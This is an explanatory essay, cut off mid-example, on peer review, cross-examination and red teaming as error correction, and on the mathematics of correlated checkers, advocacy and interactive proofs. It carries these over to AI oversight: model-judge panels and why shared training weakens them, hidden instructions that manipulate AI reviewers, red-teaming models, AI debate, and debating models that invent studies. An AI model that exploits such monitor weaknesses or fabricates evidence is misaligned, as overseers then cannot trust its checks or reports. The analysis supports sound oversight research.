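# Peer review, cross-examination and adversarial testing as error correction, and what transfers to AI systems

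## Three ways institutions catch errors, and their machine counterparts

Peer review, cross-examination and adversarial testing are procedures for finding errors in other people's work. Scientific journals use peer review, common-law courts use cross-examination, and armies, engineers and software companies use adversarial testing. These institutions all assume that competent, honest people can still be wrong and are badly placed to notice their own errors.

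AI developers have adopted similar procedures, mostly for large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. The same model can draft, criticise or grade an answer, depending on its instructions. It can therefore also act as a checker, meaning any person or model that examines a claim made by another person or model.

Philosophers considered criticism central to knowledge long before AI systems existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. Mill expected open criticism to improve people's beliefs and their reasons for holding them, while Popper thought its function was to eliminate false theories. Institutions now use criticism for both purposes. A journal editor sends a paper back for repair, while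 a cross-examiner usually wants the jury to discount the witness's testimony.

### Journal peer review

Suppose a hospital team has run a trial in which patients on a new blood-pressure tablet had fewer strokes than patients on an old one. The team sends its manuscript to a medical journal, where an editor decides whether it suits the journal and merits review. If it does, the editor invites specialists in the field to review it. *The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) describes two reviewers as the generally accepted minimum. One reviewer points out in a written report that the team left out patients who stopped taking the tablet, which could make the new tablet look more effective than it is. The team revises the paper and answers each comment in a "rebuttal letter". After major revisions, the paper often goes back to the reviewers for another round.

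Reviewers advise the editor, who decides whether to publish. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal need not follow its reviewers' recommendations, favourable or not, and an editor may reject an article even after accepting it. An editor may also turn down sound work because it does not fit the journal. Peer review has long been used to select papers as well as correct them. Drozdz and Ladomery date review before publication to 1731, when the editor of *Medical Essays and Observations* sent articles to knowledgeable readers for help in choosing among them, not to validate their contents.

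Reviewers see the manuscript and any supplementary files. They do not watch the experiment and often do not have the raw data, so an invented measurement can look like a real one.

Reviewers also have little to gain. Journals almost never pay them. Drozdz and Ladomery list the usual motives as keeping up with the field, a line on the CV, a sense of duty and the hope that others will return the favour. Most reviews are anonymous, so a careful one does little for the reviewer's reputation. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites an ecology journal that lets reviewers sign their reports, where only 5.6% do. Editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the topic, and the people who know it best are often the authors' competitors, who have the expertise to find real faults but also some motive to allege false ones.

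### Cross-examination

In a common-law trial, the side that calls a witness questions them first, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines them. Owens (2026) retells a famous example in *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*. A man was suing over an injured arm, and the English barrister F. E. Smith sympathetically asked him to show the court how high he could now lift it. The man raised it gingerly to his shoulder. Smith then asked how high he could lift it before the accident, and the man raised it higher.

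Owens, an Australian federal judge, wonders whether such stories are entirely true, and thinks they are misleading anyway because they feature liars. Most cross-examination concerns honest people who misperceived or misremembered something, such as when the light was poor, the view was obstructed, or the event was long ago. Owens recommends a method from Victorian writers on advocacy, in which the lawyer compares the disputed detail with the surrounding undisputed facts and shows that it does not fit them.

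A cross-examiner sees more than a journal reviewer in one respect, because a witness has to answer follow-up questions on the spot. The lawyer can also compare the answers with the client's account, the documents and the other witnesses' evidence. The lawyer's side benefits if damaging testimony loses its force, but a jury or judge makes the decision, and the judge also controls the questioning. Under Rule 611, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an American federal court should keep the questioning effective for determining the truth and protect witnesses from harassment. Cross-examination should normally cover only the subject of the earlier testimony and the witness's credibility.

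Common-law courts did without cross-examination for centuries. They relied on the oath and barred witnesses they expected to lie, including the parties themselves. *Cross-Examination*, by Epstein, follows the historian John Langbein in dating regular cross-examination by defence lawyers to the 1730s, except in treason trials. Langbein argues that false testimony had become profitable, because the state paid rewards for evidence that led to serious convictions and let accomplices testify against their associates. Prosecutors had also begun to use lawyers. Defence lawyers came in to counter witnesses with a motive to lie, which is a narrower job than discovering the truth in general.

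John Henry Wigmore, the American who wrote a standard treatise on evidence, said cross-examination was beyond any doubt "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *Cross-Examination* (Stryker, 1952) quotes the passage at length, including parts that later admirers tend to omit. Wigmore allowed that cross-examination may occupy the place that torture held in medieval continental procedure. He also conceded that a skilful lawyer can make the truth look like falsehood, but thought proper control could remedy this abuse.

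Epstein searched a database in January 2007 and found 483 American court decisions containing Wigmore's phrase, the earliest from 1908. That repetition doesn't show the claim is true. Wigmore based it on the settled conviction of experienced lawyers, who see which witnesses break down but seldom learn which ones were telling the truth. Owens quotes the line with the reservation "whether or not that is in fact true". Experiments and trial records provide more direct evidence.

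### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people or models are given the task of making a system fail. For example, a company that sells shoes online might hire people to find out whether a thief could steal its customers' card numbers. The testers guess passwords, send staff a fake message from the head office, and type commands into the box meant for a delivery address. Then they report what worked. Adversarial testing is also called red teaming, after military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy.

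The testers' access depends on the contract. Some start with only the public website, as a real attacker would. Others get the source code and a staff account, which lets them search faster and more thoroughly. They earn a fee or, in a "bug bounty" scheme, a payment for each fault they report. The system's owner decides what the testers may touch and which faults to repair. No editor or jury rules on the findings, so an owner who dislikes them can often ignore them.

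Adversarial testing produces unusually strong evidence when it finds a flaw. A tester who steals a system's card numbers can show the owner how to repeat the theft, which leaves little room for dispute. A failed attempt shows only that one person didn't get in with the time and access they had.

### Redundancy and opposition

These procedures rely on two principles, redundancy and opposition. Redundancy means that several checkers examine the same thing separately, in the hope that one sees what another missed. Opposition means that someone gains by finding the fault. Peer review relies mainly on redundancy, with some unplanned opposition when a reviewer is a rival. Cross-examination relies on opposition, usually from a single lawyer. Adversarial testing creates opposition by assigning people to find faults, and an owner who hires a second team adds redundancy.

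The principles have different weak points. Redundancy needs no hostility, but extra checkers help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Opposition gives checkers a reason to keep searching where an unpaid reviewer would stop, but they gain from apparent faults as well as real ones. Stryker, a practising trial lawyer, begins by calling the truth the only legitimate object of a trial, and a few pages later calls persuasion the lawyer's sole object in the courtroom. Both claims can hold only if the contest between two persuaders tends to favour the side that is right.

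It does not always do so. Owens describes a dispute over a tailor's bill in which a witness swore that one sleeve of a coat was longer than the other. The barrister Thomas Erskine went over this slowly, then angrily asked whether the witness denied that one sleeve was *shorter* than the other. The startled witness denied it, which contradicted the earlier testimony but revealed nothing about the coat.

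In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court relied on both peer review and cross-examination. Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, claiming it had caused their children's birth defects. The company pointed out that no published study had found that the drug caused malformations in humans. The families' experts responded partly with their own reanalysis of those studies, but no journal had reviewed or published the reanalysis. The lower courts refused to admit the experts' testimony because scientists did not generally accept their methods.

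The Supreme Court set that test aside. It told judges to ask whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and listed considerations that might help: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, and its acceptance in the field. Peer review counted because scrutiny by other scientists raises the chance of detecting a flaw in the method. The Court did not require it, since some good work is too new or too specialised to have reached a journal. For evidence that is "shaky but admissible", the Court named vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as proper means of attack.

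Peer review helps a judge decide what the jury may hear, and cross-examination helps the jury decide what to believe. This is sensible if two empirical assumptions hold, and a legal ruling cannot make them true. The first is that reviewers find flaws in methods. The second is that jurors can follow the cross-examination of an expert well enough to discount a bad expert.

### Noticing, believing, changing

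To correct an error, someone must notice it, the people with authority over the claim must believe the report, and the claim must then change. Each step can fail while the others succeed, so an error can be found and still not be corrected.

In the Tichborne case, cross-examination put a claimant's contradictions on the record but failed to convince part of the public. The man claimed to be the missing heir to an English estate. In the civil trial of 1871–72, John Duke Coleridge took his time cross-examining him, collecting as many misstatements as possible for later use. The claimant never broke down, and Owens reports that his supporters cited this as proof of his honesty.

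Published science has more trouble with the last step. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper claimed to show a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Other researchers looked for the link and did not find it, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes work by John Ioannidis and collaborators on how contradicted results persist in the literature. Rejection by a journal also does not correct a manuscript if its authors send it unchanged to another.

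Adversarial testing checks the claim that a system is safe to use. Developers may be tempted to fix only the failure that testers demonstrate. For example, a web shop might block the exact command the testers typed, while a slightly different command still works.

### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, asks what a community must be like for criticism to correct it. Longino begins from the gap between data and theory. Data may consist of correlations, for instance, while the hypothesis asserts a cause. Background assumptions bridge the gap, and people who share an assumption rarely notice that they are making it. Exposing it takes critics with other points of view, and a community in which their criticism has some effect. Longino names four conditions:

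- **Venues.** There are publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent: its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders appeal to public standards, which oblige members to answer relevant criticism and spare them the rest. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
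- **Tempered equality of authority.** Agreement must not result from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenters. Not everyone has equal authority on every question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people can lose their standing by failing to respond to criticism.

Longino wrote about scientific communities, so applying the conditions to a trial or a security test stretches them. They are still useful because they cover whether people believe a report of an error and act on it, as well as whether anyone notices the error. Peer review provides a mostly confidential venue, and whether an objection leads to any change depends heavily on one editor. A trial is usually public, has elaborate standards and gives both sides the right to question witnesses, though a side with money can hire a better questioner. Private adversarial testing meets the conditions least well, since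 the system's owner controls the venue and decides what happens to the findings.

### The machine counterparts

The closest machine counterpart to peer review is a panel of model judges, which are models that rate an output or choose between answers. Several judges assess the same output, and a program combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote. Like reviewers, they typically see only the finished text, not the events behind it. Reviewers can be biased by career interests or rivalries, whereas the judges' biases come from their training and instructions. The judges may also have been trained on much the same text, so a panel may provide fewer independent checks than it has members.

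The vote differs from peer review more than it seems to, because an editor reads the reviewers' reasons and can reject a paper when only one of three has found a fatal mistake. Under a majority vote, that reviewer would be outvoted. Peer review itself has also begun to involve models. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that large publishers are testing AI for screening manuscripts, and warn that hidden instructions in a document can manipulate a model's output. The ICMJE tells reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using such tools.

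Judged debate is the counterpart of cross-examination. Two models argue opposite sides of a question and attack each other's case, and a human or another model decides. The models oppose each other because they are instructed to win or trained with rewards for winning. But judged debate has no witness. A cross-examiner questions someone who was there, and can draw out facts that appear in no document. A debating model is closer to a lawyer, and the other side can test its argument but not its memory of an event.

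Adversarial testing keeps its name and most of its method when applied to AI systems. People or other models write inputs meant to make a model give dangerous instructions, state falsehoods or misuse its tools. Some testers have only the chat window that any customer has, while others can inspect the model's internal workings. The developer usually decides which failures matter and whether to release the model anyway, much as a company does when testers find flaws in its website.

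## Theory: when more checkers remove more errors

The mathematical case for redundancy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes between two answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares only groups of odd size, which avoids ties.

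For example, three checkers each decide whether a paper contains a serious error, and each is independently wrong on 20% of papers. Exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6% of papers, and all three on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so the majority is wrong on 10.4%. With five such checkers, the majority would be wrong on 5.8%, and with nine, on 2.0%.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 is valid only if the errors are independent. Otherwise the majority could do much better or much worse than the calculation gives. If no two of the three checkers ever err on the same paper, the majority is always right. If each pair errs together on its own separate 10% of papers, each checker is still wrong on 20%, but the majority is wrong on 30%, which is worse than relying on a single checker.

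The accuracy of a majority also depends on the checkers' ability. Three independent checkers who are each wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 65% of the time. Unequal ability can also make a majority less accurate than its best member. If a checker who is wrong on 10% of papers joins two who are wrong on 40%, their majority is wrong on 21%, so an editor who knows which checker is best would do better to rely on that one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal ability as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better.

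### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The same arithmetic appears in early computing. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could complete a long calculation when any of its parts might misfire. One solution was to run three copies of the machine on the same input and feed their outputs into a part that passes on the majority signal. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which is again 10.4% when *e* is 20%. He stated explicitly that this requires the errors on the three incoming lines to be independent.

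The part that takes the vote can also fail. If it misfires 5% of the time, the 10.4% error rate rises to 14.4%. Von Neumann showed that when a machine votes at stage after stage, its error rate can settle at a low level only if the voting part misfires less than one time in six. Otherwise the error rate approaches 50%. That limit assumes the most favourable wiring, and his first complete design needed parts that misfired less than 0.73% of the time. A program that counts model judges' votes will almost never miscount, but an editor can misjudge reviewers' reports, and inviting more reviewers does not correct the editor's own errors.

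Von Neumann's later design replaced every wire with a bundle and read the bundle's signal from the great majority of its wires. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. If its parts misfired 0.5% of the time, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. Gains this steep are typical when errors are independent.

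Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires between stages to keep their errors independent. When one wire splits into three, all three carry the same mistake, so a vote among them cannot correct it. After shuffling, each vote combines signals that arrived by different routes. Von Neumann warned that without this randomness, errors may tend "to be amplified instead of canceled out".

His parts misfire at random, as a worn tube does. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that identical copies of a program contain identical design faults, so an input that triggers a fault makes every copy fail at once. Repeated runs of one AI model fall somewhere in between. If its answers vary from run to run, a vote can cancel some of the variation, but a mistake learned in training will tend to recur.

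### Cases that mislead everyone

Now suppose that 10% of papers mislead every checker, perhaps because the authors invented a measurement that looks real. On the remaining 90%, each checker errs independently one time in nine. Each is still wrong on 20% of papers overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But the majority is wrong on 13.1% of papers: the 10% that mislead everyone, plus 3.1% on which at least two checkers happen to err, which is the only part that extra checkers can reduce.

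| Number of checkers | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 10% of papers mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Ever more | approaches 0% | approaches 10% |

The difference is small with three checkers, and someone testing that many might not notice it. It becomes serious when they extrapolate to nine.

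The effect of shared errors is also much larger when one objection is enough to reject a paper, as it can be for a journal editor. Suppose every paper is flawed, so the only possible error is missing the flaw. Three checkers with independent errors would all miss it in 0.8% of papers. If 10% of the papers mislead every checker, all three miss it in 10.1%. The editor's rule still catches more flaws than a majority vote, but it loses most of its advantage.

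The checkers in this example may never have met, but their errors are still correlated. If a paper is known to be an ordinary one, the second checker's chance of error is one in nine whether or not the first checker was wrong, so their errors are independent *given the paper's difficulty*. In practice nobody knows beforehand which papers are misleading, so a mistake by the first checker is a sign that this paper may be misleading, and the second checker's chance of error rises from 20% to 56%. With plain independence, which Condorcet's theorem requires, it would stay at 20%. Keeping checkers in separate rooms can make their errors independent given difficulty, but it can't secure plain independence.

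### Shared difficulty

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to copy von Neumann's method. Separate teams would write the same program, and the system would use the majority output. The engineers hoped separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that was unlikely.

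They imagined a large population of programmers who all write to the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programmers whose programs fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail would be the squared average. The variance is never negative, so programs from this population fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. In the example with misleading papers, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.071, so two checkers are both wrong on 11.1% of papers instead of 4%.

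Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the point with two coins. Each comes up tails 40% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. If someone picks the setting at random, each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, not 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

Slight variation in difficulty across inputs can have large effects when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered an example in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes failures in more than a tenth of the programmers' programs. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but in their example it takes seventeen. They chose the numbers for illustration because they had little data on how difficulty varies in real software.

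They also found patterns in which adding programs eventually does harm. A larger panel is more likely to be right on easy inputs, but this gain levels off, while the panel also becomes more likely to be wrong on an input that 60% of programmers get wrong. In one of their examples, seven programs did better than any other number.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one team and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and which can be negative. Suppose one checker errs on 40% of statistical papers and never on laboratory papers, another does the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. Each is wrong on 20% of papers,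 but they are never wrong together, whereas independent checkers with the same error rates would both be wrong on 4% of papers.

That is a reason to choose checkers with different weaknesses, but it is hard to turn into a rule for panels. For some systems in which one working program is enough, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute different methods among the programs. For systems that need two out of three programs to be right, the only simple answers they found depended on constraints nobody could verify in practice.

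Diversity also has drawbacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study how debugging can make each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. The same could happen to model judges if developers correct them with the same examples.

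### Common causes

Many influences contribute to difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. A secret ballot stops one voter from influencing another, but it doesn't correct the error if a witness deceived them both. Journal reviewers who read the same manuscript all lack the information it omits, so a third reviewer may be no better placed to notice the omissions than the first two.

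Condorcet's theorem requires voters to err independently and to be right more often than wrong, but no single description of their circumstances makes both conditions plausible. If the description specifies everything the voters share, including their evidence and training, their remaining errors are independent. But they would then have to be right more often than wrong in every set of circumstances, including those in which an honest-seeming witness is lying, which is implausible. If the description is vaguer and covers both honest and lying witnesses, the voters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated.

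Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, resolve this by assuming less about the voters' competence. Voters may do worse than a coin toss in some circumstances, as long as they do better by any given margin at least as often as they do worse by that margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Eckhardt and Lee had used almost the same condition to guarantee that several programs would, on average, fail less often than one.

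The encyclopedia entry describes one possible exception. If each doctor runs a separate test on the same patient, and the tests' errors are independent, each additional doctor adds new evidence. There may be no fixed limit on what the group can learn this way, although according to the entry, real tests are probably never free of common influences. In science, this is a reason to repeat an experiment rather than ask another person to read the report.

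### Copying

Checkers can also copy each other's opinions. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers' track records are as good as the guru's, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them.

The argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose a checker approves 80% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. Approval is four times as likely if the paper is sound, so it multiplies the odds of soundness by four. If the odds were even before, the paper is now 80% likely to be sound. A second approval, from a checker with independent errors, multiplies the odds by four again and raises the probability to 94%. A follower would have approved the paper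 whether it was sound or flawed, so the follower's approval multiplies the odds by one and leaves the probability at 80%.

A second checker who goes along with the first only 80% or even 40% of the time still adds nothing if that rate is the same for sound and flawed papers. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second checker does add something if the two find the same papers hard but don't copy each other. If everyone misjudges 10% of sound papers and 10% of flawed ones, as in the earlier example, a second approval multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by 1.6.

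The independence that matters here is conditional on whether the claim is true. Two good checkers will usually agree because both respond to the facts, so their agreement doesn't show that one copied the other. Goldman asks whether the second checker is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

A checker can therefore learn from another and still contribute. Goldman's example is someone who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague never considered, and agrees only after finding answers to them. That person might have dissented if they had found no answers. Discussion between checkers can spread evidence as well as mistakes.

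The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from some third person. When experts are divided, a smaller group that is more reliable and less interdependent can outweigh a larger one. In Goldman's example, creationists would not deserve more trust than evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them. Goldman's position seems more reasonable than Pollock's for model judges too, because their training can overlap so much.

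### The effective number of checkers

The correlation between checkers' errors measures these kinds of dependence on a single scale. The survey statistician Leslie Kish studied a similar problem in polling, where ten people from one street give a pollster less information than ten people from across the country. His formula converts a panel of *k* correlated checkers into an effective number of independent ones.

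To derive it, score each checker 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Let each score have variance *v*, and let every pair of scores have correlation *r*. The variance of the total score is the sum of the *k* separate variances plus a contribution of *rv* from each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, or *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average score:

*v* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

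The average of *n* independent checkers would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* is 0, every checker on the panel counts in full, and if *r* is 1, the whole panel counts as one checker. For values in between, the effective number of checkers approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.4, nine checkers count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, a hundred count as 2.46, and no panel can exceed 2.5. Halving the correlation to 0.2 would make the nine checkers count as 3.5, more than a panel of any size could reach at 0.4.

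Experiments have measured such correlations in people, programs and models. The effective number of checkers describes how much the panel's average score varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose no checker ever errs on one half of the papers, and each has an independent 40% chance of erring on each paper in the other half. Each checker is then wrong on 20% of papers overall, the correlation between checkers is 0.25, and the effective number can never exceed 4. Yet the majority of a very large panel would almost never be wrong, because each checker is more likely to be right than wrong on every paper. Suppose instead that 10% of papers mislead everyone and checkers err independently on the rest, with each still wrong on 20% overall. The correlation is then 0.44, and the majority's error rate never falls below 10%.

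Whether a panel has such a floor depends on whether there are cases that most checkers get wrong, which a single correlation does not reveal. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt about earlier software models, questioning whether one coefficient could capture how joint failures vary from input to input.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between the errors two checkers find can also help estimate how many they both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later checks what share of a second catch carries the mark.

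Suppose one checker finds 12 errors in a document and another finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The first checker found 6 of the second checker's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the document has 20. Together the checkers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so an estimated 4 remain undetected. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6.

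The estimate is rough when the counts are this small. One fewer shared error would raise it from 20 to 24, and one more would lower it to 17. Someone also has to remove false positives from both lists first, because a false positive that only one checker reports adds to that checker's count but not to the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

Correlation usually has the opposite effect. The calculation treats the second checker's finds as a fair sample of all the errors, but if some errors are easier to see, both checkers will tend to find those. Suppose a document has 10 obvious errors, which each checker finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each checker finds 13 errors, and about 9 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 19 errors, when there are 30. The checkers would conclude that they had missed about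 2 errors, when they had missed about 13.

If checkers have different specialities, the formula can instead overestimate the number of unseen errors, because one who looks mainly at the statistics and one who looks mainly at the citations will find few errors in common. Copying produces the worst underestimate. If the second checker hands in the first checker's list of 12, the overlap is complete and the estimated number of unseen errors is zero.

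## Theory: when opposing parties bring out the truth

Unlike redundancy, which works when checkers make different mistakes, opposition works when each side has a reason to reveal what the other would hide and the person deciding can tell which side is right. Economists have studied these conditions in trials and lobbying, and computer scientists have studied them for weak computers that must check the work of powerful ones.

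### Withheld evidence

Suppose a manufacturer knows how safe its new tablet is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can prove it to a regulator. The manufacturer may keep quiet but cannot forge a result. If the regulator assumes the worst about silence, a manufacturer with a 5 will publish. Silence then implies a 4 at most, so a manufacturer with a 4 does better by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so only a manufacturer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. The regulator therefore learns the grade in every case, without an opposing party to challenge the manufacturer.

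Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands the parties' motives and knows which facts matter. But decision-makers may not know this much. A regulator who has never heard of liver tests will not notice that the manufacturer left them out, but a rival who wants the tablet rejected has a strong incentive to mention them. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for a decision-maker's ignorance and even for a lack of suspicion.

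But competition is not always enough. If the rival's tablet also damages the liver, neither company will bring up the tests. The same can happen in a trial when a fact would embarrass both sides.

The argument also assumes that the parties don't benefit from lying. Vaccari (2023) notes that their information is reliable in this way when misreporting is prohibitively difficult or risky, but that in many situations the difficulty and risk are manageable. Courts make lying riskier by punishing perjury. A language model can invent a study with almost no effort, so the judge of a debate between models needs some way to check the evidence they quote.

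### Paying two advocates

Someone also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans to look for it instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument.

In a simple example, a council can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. It has reason to make a change if it has evidence for only that change, and reason to leave the road alone if it has evidence for both changes or neither. The council cannot verify how hard an investigator worked, so it can only base pay on the decision. An investigator who finds a case for widening and then a case for narrowing therefore earns the same as one who did no work, because the decision is the same.

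Suppose each search takes £100 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. A lone investigator who earns a bonus if the road changes has a 40% chance of earning it by searching for one kind of evidence. Searching for both kinds raises that chance to only 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because the road changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The bonus must be £1,250 for the extra 8 percentage points to be worth £100, so the council pays £600 on average for £200 of work. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second would lower the investigator's chance of a bonus, and no bonus would be large enough.

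If two advocates search instead, each earning a bonus only if the council adopts their side, each wins 24% of the time. A bonus of £417 is therefore enough, and the council pays £200 on average for the same £200 of work. The advantage comes entirely from the limits on pay. The council would not need two advocates if a single investigator cared about making the right decision about the road, or if it could pay the investigator directly for evidence.

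Timing complicates this, because if one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and gives up unless that outcome pays too. But paying for the status quo also rewards advocates who don't search. Beniers and colleagues show that taking turns reduces the problem, because the council can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found. They compare this with government budgets, where spending ministries make their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search.

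### Unequal sides

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that adversarial trials are wasteful because one side is usually in the wrong, and whatever that side spends goes into misleading the court.

Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi offered a partial answer in 1996. Advocates show a jury only the evidence that helps them, but the side that is right can find such evidence more easily. For example, suppose 60% of the records in a dispute favour the claimant. If each side reads 100 records and shows only the helpful ones, the jury sees 60 for the claimant and 40 for the defendant. A naive jury that just counts the records gets the right proportion.

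This depends on the sides searching equally hard. If the claimant can afford to read 300 records, the jury sees 180 against 40, and its estimate rises to 82%. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, presents a theory in which competition widens such a gap. As evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and its opponent collects more. Participants in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time.

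A sophisticated jury could allow for the difference in budgets. Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that this kind of inference can make two advocates better than a neutral investigator who is just as well informed, because the decision-maker can put the burden of proof on the side more likely to have evidence and count that side's silence against it. But when evidence is expensive to find, a side may be silent only because it didn't look.

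### Suspects in separate rooms

The theory of interactive proofs covers cases in which the decision-maker could not work through the full evidence even if someone produced it. A "verifier" with limited computing time questions a "prover" that has unlimited computing power and may give false answers. Computer scientists study which class of questions the verifier can settle correctly.

| Class | Questions in the class | Help that a verifier needs |
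|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can answer in reasonable time | None |
| NP | Those where a "yes" has a short proof, like a completed sudoku | One written proof |
| PSPACE | Those a computer can answer with reasonable memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play | One prover to question, or two who debate |
| NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that may be far too long to read, though each step is easy to check | Two provers who cannot communicate |

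"Reasonable" means the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Each class contains the ones above it. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the two-prover result around 1990.

A second prover helps for the same reason that it helps a detective to question two suspects separately. A suspect questioned alone can invent details as the detective asks for them, making each one fit the earlier answers. When two suspects claim to have been at the same dinner and are questioned in separate rooms, neither knows what the detective is asking the other. The detective can ask one who sat on either side of the host, ask the other who sat on the host's left, and compare the answers. To be safe, the suspects must agree on every detail beforehand. The detective is then in effect examining a fixed document, and can test it at random points without hearing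 all of it.

A few random questions could still miss one false detail among millions. The mathematical proof deals with this by requiring the provers to state their story in a redundant code, where any falsehood creates contradictions in many places, but ordinary testimony has no such code.

The provers may plan together beforehand for as long as they like. The method works even if the two provers are identical, as long as they cannot communicate during the questioning. For a similar reason, courts often keep witnesses out of the room until they testify. A panel of model judges, by contrast, becomes less useful when its members share the same training.

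### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate to answer questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

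One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version of the game, Alice claims that seven of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime, when there are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that range in turn.

- 0 to 15 contains seven primes (false)
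  - 0 to 7 contains four (true)
  - 8 to 15 contains three (false)
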